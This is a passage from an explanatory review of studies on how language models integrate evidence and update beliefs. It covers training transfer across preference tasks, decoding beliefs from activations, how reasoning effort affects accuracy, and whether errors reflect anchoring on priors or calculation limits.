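The models trained on flights also did better at recommending hotels, a task with the same structure. After five rounds they were right 59 to 66% of the time, compared with 36 to 41% without training. In a shopping task with real products, they reached 69 to 73%, compared with 43 to 59% without training. Models trained on shopping reached 81 to 84%.

The final scores overstate how much better the models became at accumulating evidence. In the shopping task, about two thirds of the trained models' final advantage was present after one round. Gemma rose from 59% after the first round to 73% after the last with training, and from 46% to 54% without it. Training therefore raised its gain over the later rounds from 8 points to 14, a smaller improvement than the 19-point gap in final scores. The early advantage may reflect better use of one observation, or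 simply being better at matching products to preferences.

This is still broader transfer than Igoe and colleagues found in biology, where almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones carried over to a new area. The tasks may explain the difference. Flights, hotels and shopping all involve inferring someone's preferences from their choices, whereas a result about a drug means something quite different from one about a DNA variant.

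To find out what the training had changed, Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded each flight model's beliefs about the user from its internal activations and gave those beliefs to a program that chooses the best flight. For the model trained on the ideal assistant's guesses, the program agreed with the ideal assistant 86% of the time, barely more than the model's own 84%. For the model trained on users' choices, the program agreed 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model itself. Part of that model's shortfall therefore came from not fully using its beliefs when choosing a flight, a step that comes after updating them.

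They also restricted which parts of the conversation the better model could attend to. Agreement fell to 68% when the model could only gather evidence directly from all the rounds, and to 56% when information could only pass from one round to the next. The smaller drop under the first restriction fits the proposal by Li and colleagues that models work out their beliefs afresh for each answer, although both restrictions lowered agreement.

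*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes a related method that trains a model to write its posterior before it answers. In a word-guessing game, the model writes whether each remaining word is still possible, then lists those that are. For films, it writes its estimate of the user's tastes and a score for each film, then recommends the film with the highest score. A tester can compare these written beliefs with the reference after each observation. But writing them also gives the model more computation before it answers, so comparing it with a model that answers at once would again mix the effects of training and computation.

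### Thinking time in an observation sweep

The clearest test of that mixture is to run the same model with more and less reasoning. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight models. In the task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three 50%. The model presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the one it thinks is different.

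To separate how well a model gathered evidence from how well it used that evidence, the researchers compared its final answers with those of an ideal observer who had seen the same results. More reasoning reduced the accuracy lost through poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, the models' predicted accuracy was 40 points higher after 15 rounds than after two. For models limited to one-token answers, the average gain was only about 3 points.

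One of the eight was GPT-OSS-20B, the best language model in the goal-recognition sweep. In an example game, the evidence switched from favouring button C to favouring A around round 11. The model's internal activations moved towards those associated with A when reasoning effort was high, but stayed near those for C when it was low. At low effort, the researchers' fitted description of its behaviour also showed the model giving early evidence too much weight.

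So GPT-OSS looked good at integrating evidence in one study but stubborn in another when it reasoned less. The label "stubborn" is tentative, though, because at low effort its final choices depended very little on the evidence, and Guiomar and colleagues warn that they can't reliably estimate how a model weights early evidence when its answers are close to random.

This bears on the comparison by Gusmão and colleagues, in which GPT-OSS wrote far more than GPT-4o before giving its scores. GPT-OSS's output grew from about 6,800 tokens with 10% of the plan to 11,200 with 70%, then fell to 7,800 with the full plan, while GPT-4o's stayed near 900 throughout. Some of GPT-OSS's improvement between 10% and 70% may come from the longer output. The drop with the full plan suggests that complete plans were easier to follow, as we would expect, since they have no gaps.

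### Was it a failure to use evidence?

Gusmão and colleagues say that it was for GPT-4o, and there is a good argument for this view. Evidence integration concerns how far predictions move, and a company that uses a model without reasoning gets the predictions the model makes that way, even if it could have done better with more time.

Reasoning can also hide a weakness, as in the coin tasks. The ProteinWorld prompts contain everything needed to calculate the likelihoods, so a model never has to judge how much a result should count. The biological hypotheses did require that judgment, and reasoning helped Qwen3 only a little on them. Its forecasts were still worse than always answering 50%.

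The opposing argument is that anchoring should mean a model's attachment to what it already believes, not a failure to calculate. By the last ProteinWorld experiment, the correct answer requires 48 likelihoods, one for each combination of six results and eight proteins. A person who couldn't multiply them at a glance wouldn't be stubborn. If the same model gets the posterior right when it can write down the steps, it understood the evidence and could follow it. Training it to put less weight on its prior could even make its answers worse.

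A failure that disappears with reasoning is therefore a real failure of the quick answer, but it isn't enough to show prior anchoring. If the model is anchored, its errors should lean towards the prior, whatever the prior is. The Gemma example can't test this because its prior was even, so an anchored answer would look the same as an underconfident one. Running the same problem twice, once with Xylocorein as the initial favourite and once with Nebulase, would distinguish them. An anchored model should stay too close to whichever protein it was told to favour, while a model that can't do the calculation might miss in either direction.

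The tester can also make the calculation easier by giving models the totals of heads and tails, which saves them from counting a long record of tosses. When Li and colleagues did this, models that answered immediately still gave the tosses far too much or too little weight, so lack of time to count can't explain those errors.

The goal-recognition sweep would benefit most from varying reasoning and observation percentage together. GPT-OSS could run at low and high effort at every observation percentage, and GPT-4o could reason before giving its scores. If GPT-OSS's curve at low effort were as flat as GPT-4o's, computation would explain much of the contrast between them. If it still rose steeply, there would be a much stronger case that the two models use evidence differently.

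Matching token counts would be a poorer control. In the button task, GPT-OSS at high effort spent about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens choosing buttons and only 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer, but across the eight models, reasoning improved the final answers most.
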